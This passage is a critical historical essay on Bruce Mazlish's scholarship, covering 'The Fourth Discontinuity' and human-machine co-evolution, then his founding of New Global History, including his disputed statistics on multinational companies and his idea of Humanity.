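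Most of the other contributors had little to say about space, and Thomas Cochran did not add even a speculative paragraph on it. For lack of money, the contributors never met to discuss their chapters. The economist Kenneth Boulding, reviewing the book in *Science*, compared the closing remarks about space to the ritual tributes to Marxism-Leninism in otherwise sensible Russian works. Mazlish had asked whether the railway's impact could serve as a "device of anticipation", and whether the project might become a prototype for later impact studies. Coopersmith answers no, or at best "not proven", to both questions, and judges the volume useless to policymakers. The book did better as history, and in 2004 Mazlish still thought it the best single volume on the nineteenth-century American railroad.

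### Freud's three blows and a fourth

Two years after the railway book, Mazlish published a much bolder comparison in his essay "The Fourth Discontinuity" (1967). It opens with a Mischa Richter cartoon from the *New Yorker* of November 1, 1958, which Ellis (2018) reproduced for a college course on language and technology. In the cartoon, a computer has printed Descartes's "Cogito, ergo sum" (I think, therefore I am).

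Mazlish took the framework of the essay from Freud. In the eighteenth of his introductory lectures on psychoanalysis, given in Vienna in 1917, Freud listed three blows that science had dealt to human self-love. Copernicus taught people that the Earth was a tiny fragment of the universe rather than its centre. Darwin showed that humans descend from animals. Psychoanalysts sought to prove that the ego is not even master in its own house, because much mental activity is unconscious.

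The word "discontinuity" came from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. In his Partisan Review essay *Freud and the Image of Man*, Bruner (1956) pointed out that Greek thinkers of the sixth century BC already saw all matter as obeying common laws. The study of people had no such early success. Thinkers insisted on breaks between humans and animals, dreams and waking reason, madness and sanity, the conscious and the unconscious, the child and the adult, and "primitive" and civilized people. Bruner called each of these a "cherished discontinuity" and thought people had powerful ways of defending the self-image that these breaks protected. Freud's contribution, he wrote, was to make people aware of continuities.

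Mazlish adopted Bruner's word and added to Freud's list the sharp break that people assume between themselves and machines. He argued that the same concepts were beginning to explain both the brain and the "thinking machine". He thought that people refused to accept this out of pride, and that their refusal fed their distrust of technology and industrial society.

Mazlish used "the fourth discontinuity" to mean the assumed break between humans and machines, which he wanted people to overcome. Several of the students whose summaries of the essay appear on City Tech OpenLab, a college course site, mistakenly describe Copernicus's discovery as the first discontinuity, although it removed one. Mazlish also used the term loosely. He told Yerxa that others had come to call Freud's three shocks "the three great discontinuities", then immediately described the fourth as "a break we must overcome".

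### The argument of the 1993 book

Mazlish explored the subject further in a course at MIT called "Man, Animals, and Machines". In April 1987 he took part in a Stanford conference on similar questions, which led to a volume with a *General Introduction* by Morton Sosna. His book *The Fourth Discontinuity: The Co-Evolution of Humans and Machines* came out in 1993. It won the Eugene M. Kayden National University Press Book Award and appeared in several translations.

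The book starts from the claim that people have wrongly assumed such breaks before. Mazlish takes his evidence from the history of science, citing Darwin and Freud, as well as Linnaeus, who classified humans with the apes, and Pavlov, whose experiments on reflexes made some behaviour look mechanical. He also used the seventeenth-century debate over whether animals are machines. Descartes held that they are, but that humans differ because they have a rational soul. Darwin made this position awkward, because if animals are machines and humans are animals, humans are machines too. But one can avoid that conclusion by denying that animals are machines, so the debate explains how the question arose but doesn't answer it.

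Mazlish then argued that humans have never existed without tools. He used "co-evolution" to mean that humans and their tools or machines shape each other's development. The idea comes from biology, where a flower and the insect that pollinates it each adapt to the other. Once early humans depended on stone tools, those with a better grip and more foresight would have fared better, and their descendants could make better tools. This is the best-supported part of the book, since archaeologists have found stone tools older than the large human brain. The analogy with biology is loose, though, because tools don't reproduce as flowers and insects do. People make each new axe by copying and altering an old one.

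Mazlish also claimed that human bodies are becoming more mechanical. His plainest examples were pacemakers and artificial joints. He traced the opposite effort, to make machines more lifelike, through automata going back to ancient China, Egypt and Greece. A later example was the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson showed in eighteenth-century Paris, which people said could eat and digest. The digestion was a trick, so the duck is better evidence of what spectators would believe than of what clockwork could do. Mazlish had a "Eureka moment" when he found a seventeenth-century surgeon's print of an opened hand with levers inside, which reminded him of a scene in *The Terminator*.

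Finally, Mazlish asked whether people are creating a new species. He drew on Charles Babbage's work, including the Difference Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a machine to calculate tables, and on the computer and biogenetic revolutions of his own time. Relying on experts, he concluded that in principle nothing prevents a computer robot from reproducing itself with variations and having new experiences. *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), a short Publishers Weekly review, reports that he called such machines "combots". He used "*Homo comboticus*" for the people who would replace "precomputer Man" as human bodies and minds grew more mechanical. The claim about robots is modest, because the mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out how a machine could build copies of itself. Whether the copies would evolve also depends on whether some variants survive and multiply better than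 others.

### Fiction as evidence

Much of the book's material comes from fiction. Mazlish discussed the golem, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend; Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*; Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot"; and the films *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. He was struck by how often the same themes recurred. Such stories are good evidence of attitudes toward machines, but not of what machines can do, since an author can make up what a robot does.

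Most of these creatures aren't machines. The golem is clay, Frankenstein builds his creature from parts of dead bodies, and Čapek's robots and the replicants of *Blade Runner* are artificial flesh. The fear in these stories may be of making living beings that escape control. If so, the stories reveal little about how people feel towards a loom or a desktop computer.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) is more useful because it contains arguments that readers can judge on their merits, as they would in an essay. A writer in Butler's imaginary country reasons that machines develop as Darwin's species do and may one day rule their makers, and the citizens destroy their machines as a precaution. A second writer replies that machines are only extra limbs that people carry outside their bodies. The dispute also anticipates a difficulty in Mazlish's own position, because a machine that extends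 a person differs from one that resembles a person.

### Do humans and machines share a nature?

The historical pattern alone cannot support the conclusion. In 1965 Mazlish had asked for a fair sampling of cases, but Freud's list contains only breaks that Freud thought science had removed. People have also wrongly assumed continuities, as when they credited storms and rivers with intentions, and science then introduced a break.

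Freud's three cases are also weaker than they look. Medieval scholars often regarded the centre of the universe as its lowest place, so it's not obvious that Copernicus demoted anyone by moving the Earth away from it. The third case was Freud's own theory, so he was ranking himself with Copernicus and Darwin. Many historians who heard Mazlish defend that theory rejected it. Bruner listed six breaks in the study of people alone, so the number four has no special significance.

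The relation between the two sides also changes from case to case. Humans and apes have common ancestors, whereas humans and calculators are connected because people design and use calculators, and perhaps because the two work in similar ways.

The most important criticism of the book came from Kirkus Reviews' early and fairly cool notice, *The Fourth Discontinuity*. The reviewer accepted as "demonstrable" that people and machines have shaped each other, but thought the idea that they share an essential nature was "destined to remain a metaphor". Mutual influence does not imply likeness. People and wheat, for example, have shaped each other for some ten thousand years without coming to share an essential nature.

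Mazlish's better argument that humans and machines are alike, made in 1967, is that the same concepts explain brains and computers. His colleague Norbert Wiener had made the case for one such concept, feedback. A thermostat and a human body both keep a steady temperature by detecting changes and correcting them. This is more than a metaphor, so the Kirkus reviewer went a little too far. But it shows that they are alike in only one respect. Engineers and neuroscientists have to find out how far the likeness extends, because a history of automata cannot settle that.

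People may well resist the comparison with machines because it hurts their pride, but their resistance is no evidence that the comparison is right. Freud had explained resistance to psychoanalysis in the same way, which made his theory harder to criticize but no better supported.

A longer Spanish review, Pérez Jiménez's *La máquina o la vida*, praised Mazlish's command of the history but objected that no device could reproduce the human unconscious. Pérez Jiménez thought it a mistake to define people by their control of the physical world and their co-evolution with machines while ignoring their inner life. Mazlish could not easily dismiss this objection, since he counted Freud's discovery of the unconscious among the three precedents for his own claim.

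The technology writer Kevin Kelly extends Mazlish's pattern in *The Fifth and Sixth Discontinuity*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He accepts the fourth discontinuity and proposes that science will next dissolve the break between matter and information, and then perhaps the one between the objective and the subjective. He expects more to follow. The series is so easy to continue that almost any distinction could be next, which counts against it as an argument.

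### Human nature and the danger from machines

Mazlish's views on human nature do not fit together well. He told Yerxa that he did not think human beings have an essence, since they are "historically evolved creatures". He later said that people would go on becoming more mechanical, but that this would not change "our essential humanity". He may have meant only that a person with a pacemaker is still recognizably a person, which is true, and children do not biologically inherit their parents' artificial parts. But if humans have no essence, nothing guarantees that larger changes will leave them much the same. In the book, he asked whether people have to remain human beings, and his *Homo comboticus* is "something like a new species".

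Mazlish said that people have long had both hopes and fears about their mechanical creations, including the fear that machines will take over, and that they generally exaggerate both. He did not predict whether a possible new species of robots would be hostile or friendly, saying that "we have no idea" how such "creatures" would relate to people.

Pérez Jiménez read the book as a diagnosis by a well-placed witness who could alert readers to the risks of the twenty-first century. But Mazlish was also recommending that people give up the assumed break between humans and machines, which he believed they had to do to live in harmony with an industrialized world.

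His two statements about danger are compatible, but the first is no reason to worry less about the second. Most of the machines people feared in the past could not reproduce or vary without human help, so the exaggeration of those fears is little evidence about machines that could do both. Mazlish recognized in 1965 how hard it is to base an analogy on something that happens only once, and the arrival of a second species able to build its own successors would be such an event.

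## Globalization as a subject for historians

Mazlish turned to globalization around 1988, when his wife, a development economist, asked him to attend a faculty seminar on global issues that she was running at Boston University. He told Yerxa that he had been an "interested bystander" to world history, which compares or connects societies across the whole world and all periods. He approved of the effort, but much of the work he saw just added a chapter on Asia or Africa to a European story and showed little interest in theory. Now he wanted to study globalization historically, but none of his colleagues seemed to care about the subject.

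### What changed after 1945

Mazlish became interested in globalization through space flight, which he had studied in the 1960s for *The Railroad and the Space Program*. He thought that satellites had transformed communications, and that multinational companies and non-governmental organizations had grown much faster as a result. He gave satellites similar credit for the environmental movement, the human rights movement and world music. Nuclear weapons and pollution also posed threats that crossed borders. He granted that all these developments had deep roots, but he considered their "intensity" and "synchronicity" unprecedented, because they were all growing strongly at the same time. He concluded that humanity was entering a new epoch and that the social sciences, which had modelled modernity on the nation-state, would have to redefine themselves.

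Dominic Sachsenmaier, a global historian who knew Mazlish for twenty years, recalls in *Reflections on Bruce Mazlish* (2016) that Mazlish dated the new epoch from the moon landing and even saw in it "the onset of a new species".

The developments on Mazlish's list reinforce one another, but satellites can't have started all of them. The first satellite went up in 1957, after the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945 and the United Nations adopted its declaration of human rights in 1948. Mazlish later added personal computers, which few people owned before the 1980s. His evidence fits a cluster of changes spread over about forty years better than a sharp break in 1945 or 1969.

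### World history, global history and New Global History

Mazlish complained of "a tremendous amount of confusion" about the names for this kind of work. In a 2004 interview, he defined global history as the part of world history that studies the processes of globalization. He used "New Global History" for his own research project, which concentrated on the period since the Second World War.

Migration, an example Mazlish used, shows how the three differ. A world historian might compare Chinese merchants in Southeast Asia with Greek colonists in the ancient Mediterranean and ask what each group brought to its neighbours. A global historian in Mazlish's sense would look for migrations that made distant regions depend on one another, such as that of Indian labourers to the sugar plantations of Mauritius, which tied Indian villages to the price of sugar in London. A new global historian would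 begin with, say, a Filipino nurse in London who wires money home and talks to her children by video. But Mazlish said that anyone studying migration today would have to go back to the diasporas of the past. New Global History therefore differs from global history mainly in its starting point.

By these definitions global history is part of world history, but Mazlish did not always treat it that way. Sachsenmaier recalls that Mazlish's "fierce attacks" on world history, which he regarded as ultimately incompatible with global history, angered many colleagues. Mazlish was milder in *Globalization* (2013), an essay for the Toynbee Prize Foundation's blog. He wrote that people often use "world history" and "global history" as synonyms, and that work in one direction need not come at the expense of another. He described global historians as supposedly more concerned with the totality of connections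 throughout the past. This is wider than his 2004 definition and leaves only New Global History with a clear boundary.

One reason for the quarrel was that many world historians study how civilizations have affected one another, while Mazlish doubted that civilizations were a useful unit. In *Civilization and Its Contents* (2004) he asked when people began to speak of civilization as a thing. The earliest use of the word he found was from 1756, in the work of the French economist Mirabeau the Elder. He told Yerxa that "civilizations do not throw up satellites", but the Soviet and American governments did, so the remark is a better argument for studying states than for moving beyond them. Mazlish accepted that the nation-state would not disappear. He wanted historians to place it in a global setting alongside what he called the new actors, chiefly multinational companies and NGOs.

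### Conferences, a course and a journal

In 1991 Mazlish and Ralph Buultjens, who taught international affairs in New York, organized a conference in Bellagio, Italy. The Toynbee Prize Foundation's tribute calls it one of the first conferences on global history, if not the first. Mazlish and Buultjens published the papers as *Conceptualizing Global History* (1993). Half the book is theory, including a chapter in which Mazlish asked whether global history was possible in a postmodernist age. The other half applies the idea to migration, the economy, human rights and music.

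More conferences followed over the next twenty years, in places including Darmstadt, Hong Kong and St. Petersburg. Raymond Grew, a University of Michigan historian who took part in many of them, writes in a 2016 tribute that each brought together scholars from several disciplines and countries, and that Mazlish usually chose the topic, the place and the participants.

At Harvard, Mazlish and the historian Akira Iriye taught a course on New Global History. Iriye and Mazlish (2012) list its topics in *New Global History*, ranging from satellite communications and multinational companies to consumerism and cities. They planned the first year for six or seven undergraduates and got about twice as many students, including four graduate students. The next time, enrolment was in the upper thirties, including fourteen graduate students. No university yet offered a graduate programme in the field,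 and Mazlish thought people could learn it only "on the job". He and Iriye also edited *The Global History Reader* (2005), a collection of essays on themes such as terrorism, the environment and human rights.

Mazlish gave his own account of the subject in *The New Global History* (2006), arguing that many factors on several continents had combined to produce globalization and that the West had not simply imposed it on everyone else. He had also told Yerxa that the field needed a journal, and in November 2007 the Berkeley Electronic Press announced *New Global Studies*, with Mazlish, Iriye and the journalist Nayan Chanda as editors.

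The first issue included good examples of what such research could do. Timothy Stoneman studied an American evangelical radio station in Liberia between 1954 and 1970. Its founders believed their message was universal, but they won converts only by adapting it to local churches and customs. The opening article, by the historian David Edgerton, was less comfortable for Mazlish because Edgerton argued that "techno-globalism", roughly the belief that technology is unifying the world, is an ideology rather than a description of reality.

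Mazlish also turned the Toynbee Prize Foundation, chartered in 1987 to support the social sciences in general, towards global history. Sources differ on when he was president. The foundation's tribute gives his term as 1986 to the late 1990s, whereas the American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists him as a trustee from 1992 to 2007 and as president from 1997 to 2006. The Academy's dates are more likely to be right, because they are exact and because the tribute's dates would mean that the foundation gave its 1986–87 prize to its own president. The tribute may mistakenly give the year he won the prize as the year he became president.

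### Mapping multinational companies

Mazlish noticed that atlases show nation-states and empires, and he proposed to "map" multinational companies in the same way. The result was *Global Inc.* (2003), an atlas by Medard Gabel, a business executive, and Henry Bruner, an economic geographer. According to BigPicture Consulting's *Global Inc*, the Ford Foundation paid for the three-year project, and the book has over 400 maps, charts and graphs. Gabel and Bruner traced the history of trading companies, mapped how individual firms in each industry had spread across the world, and discussed the firms' effects and how governments might regulate them. The chief executive of BP, one of the companies in the atlas, wrote the foreword. The New Press' *Global Inc*, the publisher's page, describes the atlas as "impartial".

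Mazlish reported that there were over 53,000 multinational companies when the project started in 1998 and over 63,000 when it finished in 2000. A chart beginning with the English and Dutch East India companies, around 1600, rises steeply after the Second World War. The totals fit figures from the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which rise from about 37,000 in the early 1990s to 77,000 in the mid-2000s. *The New Leviathans*, Outlook India's review of the atlas, gives a figure of only three thousand for 1990, which conflicts with these totals. The year may be a slip for 1900.

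The count is a poor measure of power, however. According to the same review, most of the 63,000 companies had fewer than 250 employees, so a small Danish firm with one office in Sweden counts as much as General Motors. Denmark ranked first with 9,356 multinationals, while the United States had 3,387, probably because countries keep their records differently.

Mazlish's most striking figure, which he credited to the United Nations, was that 51 of the world's 100 largest "possessors of GDP" were multinational companies. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces in a year, so companies do not have one. The same number appears in *Top 200* (Anderson and Cavanagh 2000), a report from a Washington research group. John Cavanagh had contributed to Mazlish's 1993 book. Anderson and Cavanagh state plainly that they compared companies' sales with countries' GDP.

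Sales and GDP are different measures. The economists De Grauwe and Camerman (2002) explain the difference with an example in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* A steel company sells wire to a tyre maker, which sells tyres to Ford, which sells cars to the public. Adding up the three companies' sales counts the wire three times. GDP counts it once, because it includes only each producer's value added, which is sales minus the cost of what the producer bought from other firms. General Motors' sales were larger than Denmark's GDP, but Denmark's GDP was about three and a half times General Motors' value added.

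De Grauwe and Camerman found 37 companies among the 100 largest economies when they used value added, though they had to estimate most of the figures from a small sample of company accounts. UNCTAD's *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002) puts the number at 29 and calls the comparison of sales with GDP "conceptually flawed". A UN body had publicly rejected the comparison about eighteen months before Mazlish credited it to the UN.

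Mazlish's more cautious claim holds up better. He warned Yerxa that one has to be careful with statistics, then said that some multinationals were wealthier than most nation-states on this index. The index measures yearly output, not wealth, but even on value added, only 43 of about 190 countries ranked above Wal-Mart. De Grauwe and Camerman add that size is not the same as power, so the "enormous power" Mazlish saw in these companies needs separate evidence, such as the tax breaks and laws they obtained.

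Mazlish also questioned whether globalization was just Americanization, citing a 40 per cent fall in the American share of multinationals over twenty-five years. The trend was uneven. In Anderson and Cavanagh's list of the 200 largest companies, the number of American firms fell from 90 in 1983 to 59 in 1995, but rose again to 82 by 1999.

### Humanity and humankind

Mazlish's later work on globalization was openly moral. He told Yerxa he felt obliged to try to push globalization "in a moral direction". He saw a dark side to it, and thought indigenous peoples were probably losing badly while the women's rights movement was gaining.

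In *The Idea of Humanity in a Global Era* (2009) he looked for a basis for this hope in the history of a word. He summarized the argument in a History News Network blog post, *Humanity* (2009). "Humankind" mainly means the biological species. "Humanity" can mean the same, but it also means the quality of being humane. Mazlish distinguished the passive victim in the phrase "crimes against humanity" from Humanity with a capital H, an active agent in whose name people pass laws and intervene against cruelty. He thought this second idea grew, without anyone intending it, out of the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders in 1945–46 and the later tribunals on Yugoslavia and Rwanda. He also thought it could become a bond beyond tribe, region and nation.

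Mazlish drew on real legal history but simplified it. He wrote that genocide was the major crime against humanity at Nuremberg. The prosecutors used the word, but the judges left it out of their judgment and called aggressive war the supreme international crime. The idea of crimes against humanity also predates 1945, as he acknowledged. Britain, France and Russia used the phrase in 1915 about the massacres of Armenians.

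His claim that Humanity acts is harder to accept. Prosecutors, judges and governments act, and they disagree about what Humanity requires. The United States, China and Russia have stayed out of the International Criminal Court, which Mazlish saw as the culmination of the movement so far.

He knew he was partly arguing for something that did not yet exist, and in passing he called the book "a moral exhortation". In 2013 he proposed a Humanity Day with parades and monuments. He also wanted research on whether people were acquiring a global identity, for example among soldiers on UN missions. The one study he could cite covered about 145 students from different countries at Leipzig, a group he recognized as self-selected. People who choose to study abroad are likely to feel more global than their neighbours at home.

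### Earlier waves of globalization

Many historians reject the idea that globalization is mainly a postwar event. In the same issue of the bulletin that printed Yerxa's interview, the development historian Robbie Robertson wrote that globalization is not the very modern condition people often take it to be, and counted at least three waves in the past five centuries. Stearns, in *Globalization in World History*, goes back to about the year 1000 and finds four moments when the process sped up. *Globalization and Global History* goes further still and finds globalization wherever people have known that they depended on one another.

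In Harvard Magazine's *History turns toward the global, the scientific, and the quantitative*, Julia McClure, a historian of the Franciscan order, said that people think global connectivity began with nineteenth-century telephone cables. Yet Franciscan friars had reached the Far East before Marco Polo and kept records of what they found there.

Grew's objection was about method. At Bellagio he warned that a term like "globalization" can be teleological, making the past look like a journey towards the present. He valued global history as a perspective because it raises new questions about any period. The subject came up at most of the later conferences, where Mazlish would point to the critical changes of the modern era, such as computers and satellites, and urge Grew to put the opposite case.

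Mazlish told Yerxa that he did not believe in teleology, and that one could draw a line through the past showing people becoming more connected over time. He replied to historians who distrusted work on recent events that "Herodotus did contemporary history". He claimed that the recent growth of globalization amounted to a new epoch, but he never denied that globalization had a past.

Whether Mazlish was right depends on the part of globalization. Trade and migration were already very large before 1914 and shrank between the wars, which fits Robertson's waves better than a single break. Nuclear weapons are different, since nobody before 1945 could have destroyed most of the world's cities within hours. Mazlish's case is strongest for dangers of this kind, and he weakened it by including world music and company counts on the same list.

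### How historians use the terms now

Global historians have mostly followed Grew. In *Global History*, Sachsenmaier (2010) places Mazlish and Buultjens among those who tried in the early 1990s to narrow the term to a clearly defined area of study. That attempt failed. *The Paradoxes of Global History* describes a field with a wide range of approaches, united mainly by opposition to Eurocentrism and to treating the nation as the natural unit of history.

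Mazlish's strict distinction between world history and global history has also largely disappeared. *From World History to Global History* (Wang, 2025) traces the success of global history to the long tradition of writing world history. Apps (2025) begins *What Have Historians Been Arguing About... global history?*, a survey for teachers, with the first issue of the *Journal of World History* in 1990. In 2008 even the Toynbee Prize went to William McNeill, the leading world historian of his generation. Several later winners, such as Jürgen Osterhammel and Kenneth Pomeranz, are best known for work on the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

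Mazlish's loose 2013 definition of global history, as the study of connections throughout the past, is the closest to current use. Some historians now think the field is still too influenced by the 1990s, when he helped found it. Middell (2026) reviews a book whose editors see global history in crisis, partly because it remained attached to the "globalization euphoria of the 1990s" and never developed a clear theory. Mazlish had earlier criticized world history for lacking a clear theory.

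New Global History survives chiefly in *New Global Studies*, the journal Mazlish founded. On the journal's web page in 2026, its publisher, De Gruyter Brill, still described the focus as "unabashedly" on globalization since the Second World War. The articles listed on EconPapers mostly fit that focus, with recent ones on Mexico's 1968 Olympics and on the United Nations and blockchain technology. But a 2025 special issue on music starts in 1850, and a 2024 article is about a history of the Black Sea published in 1788–89.
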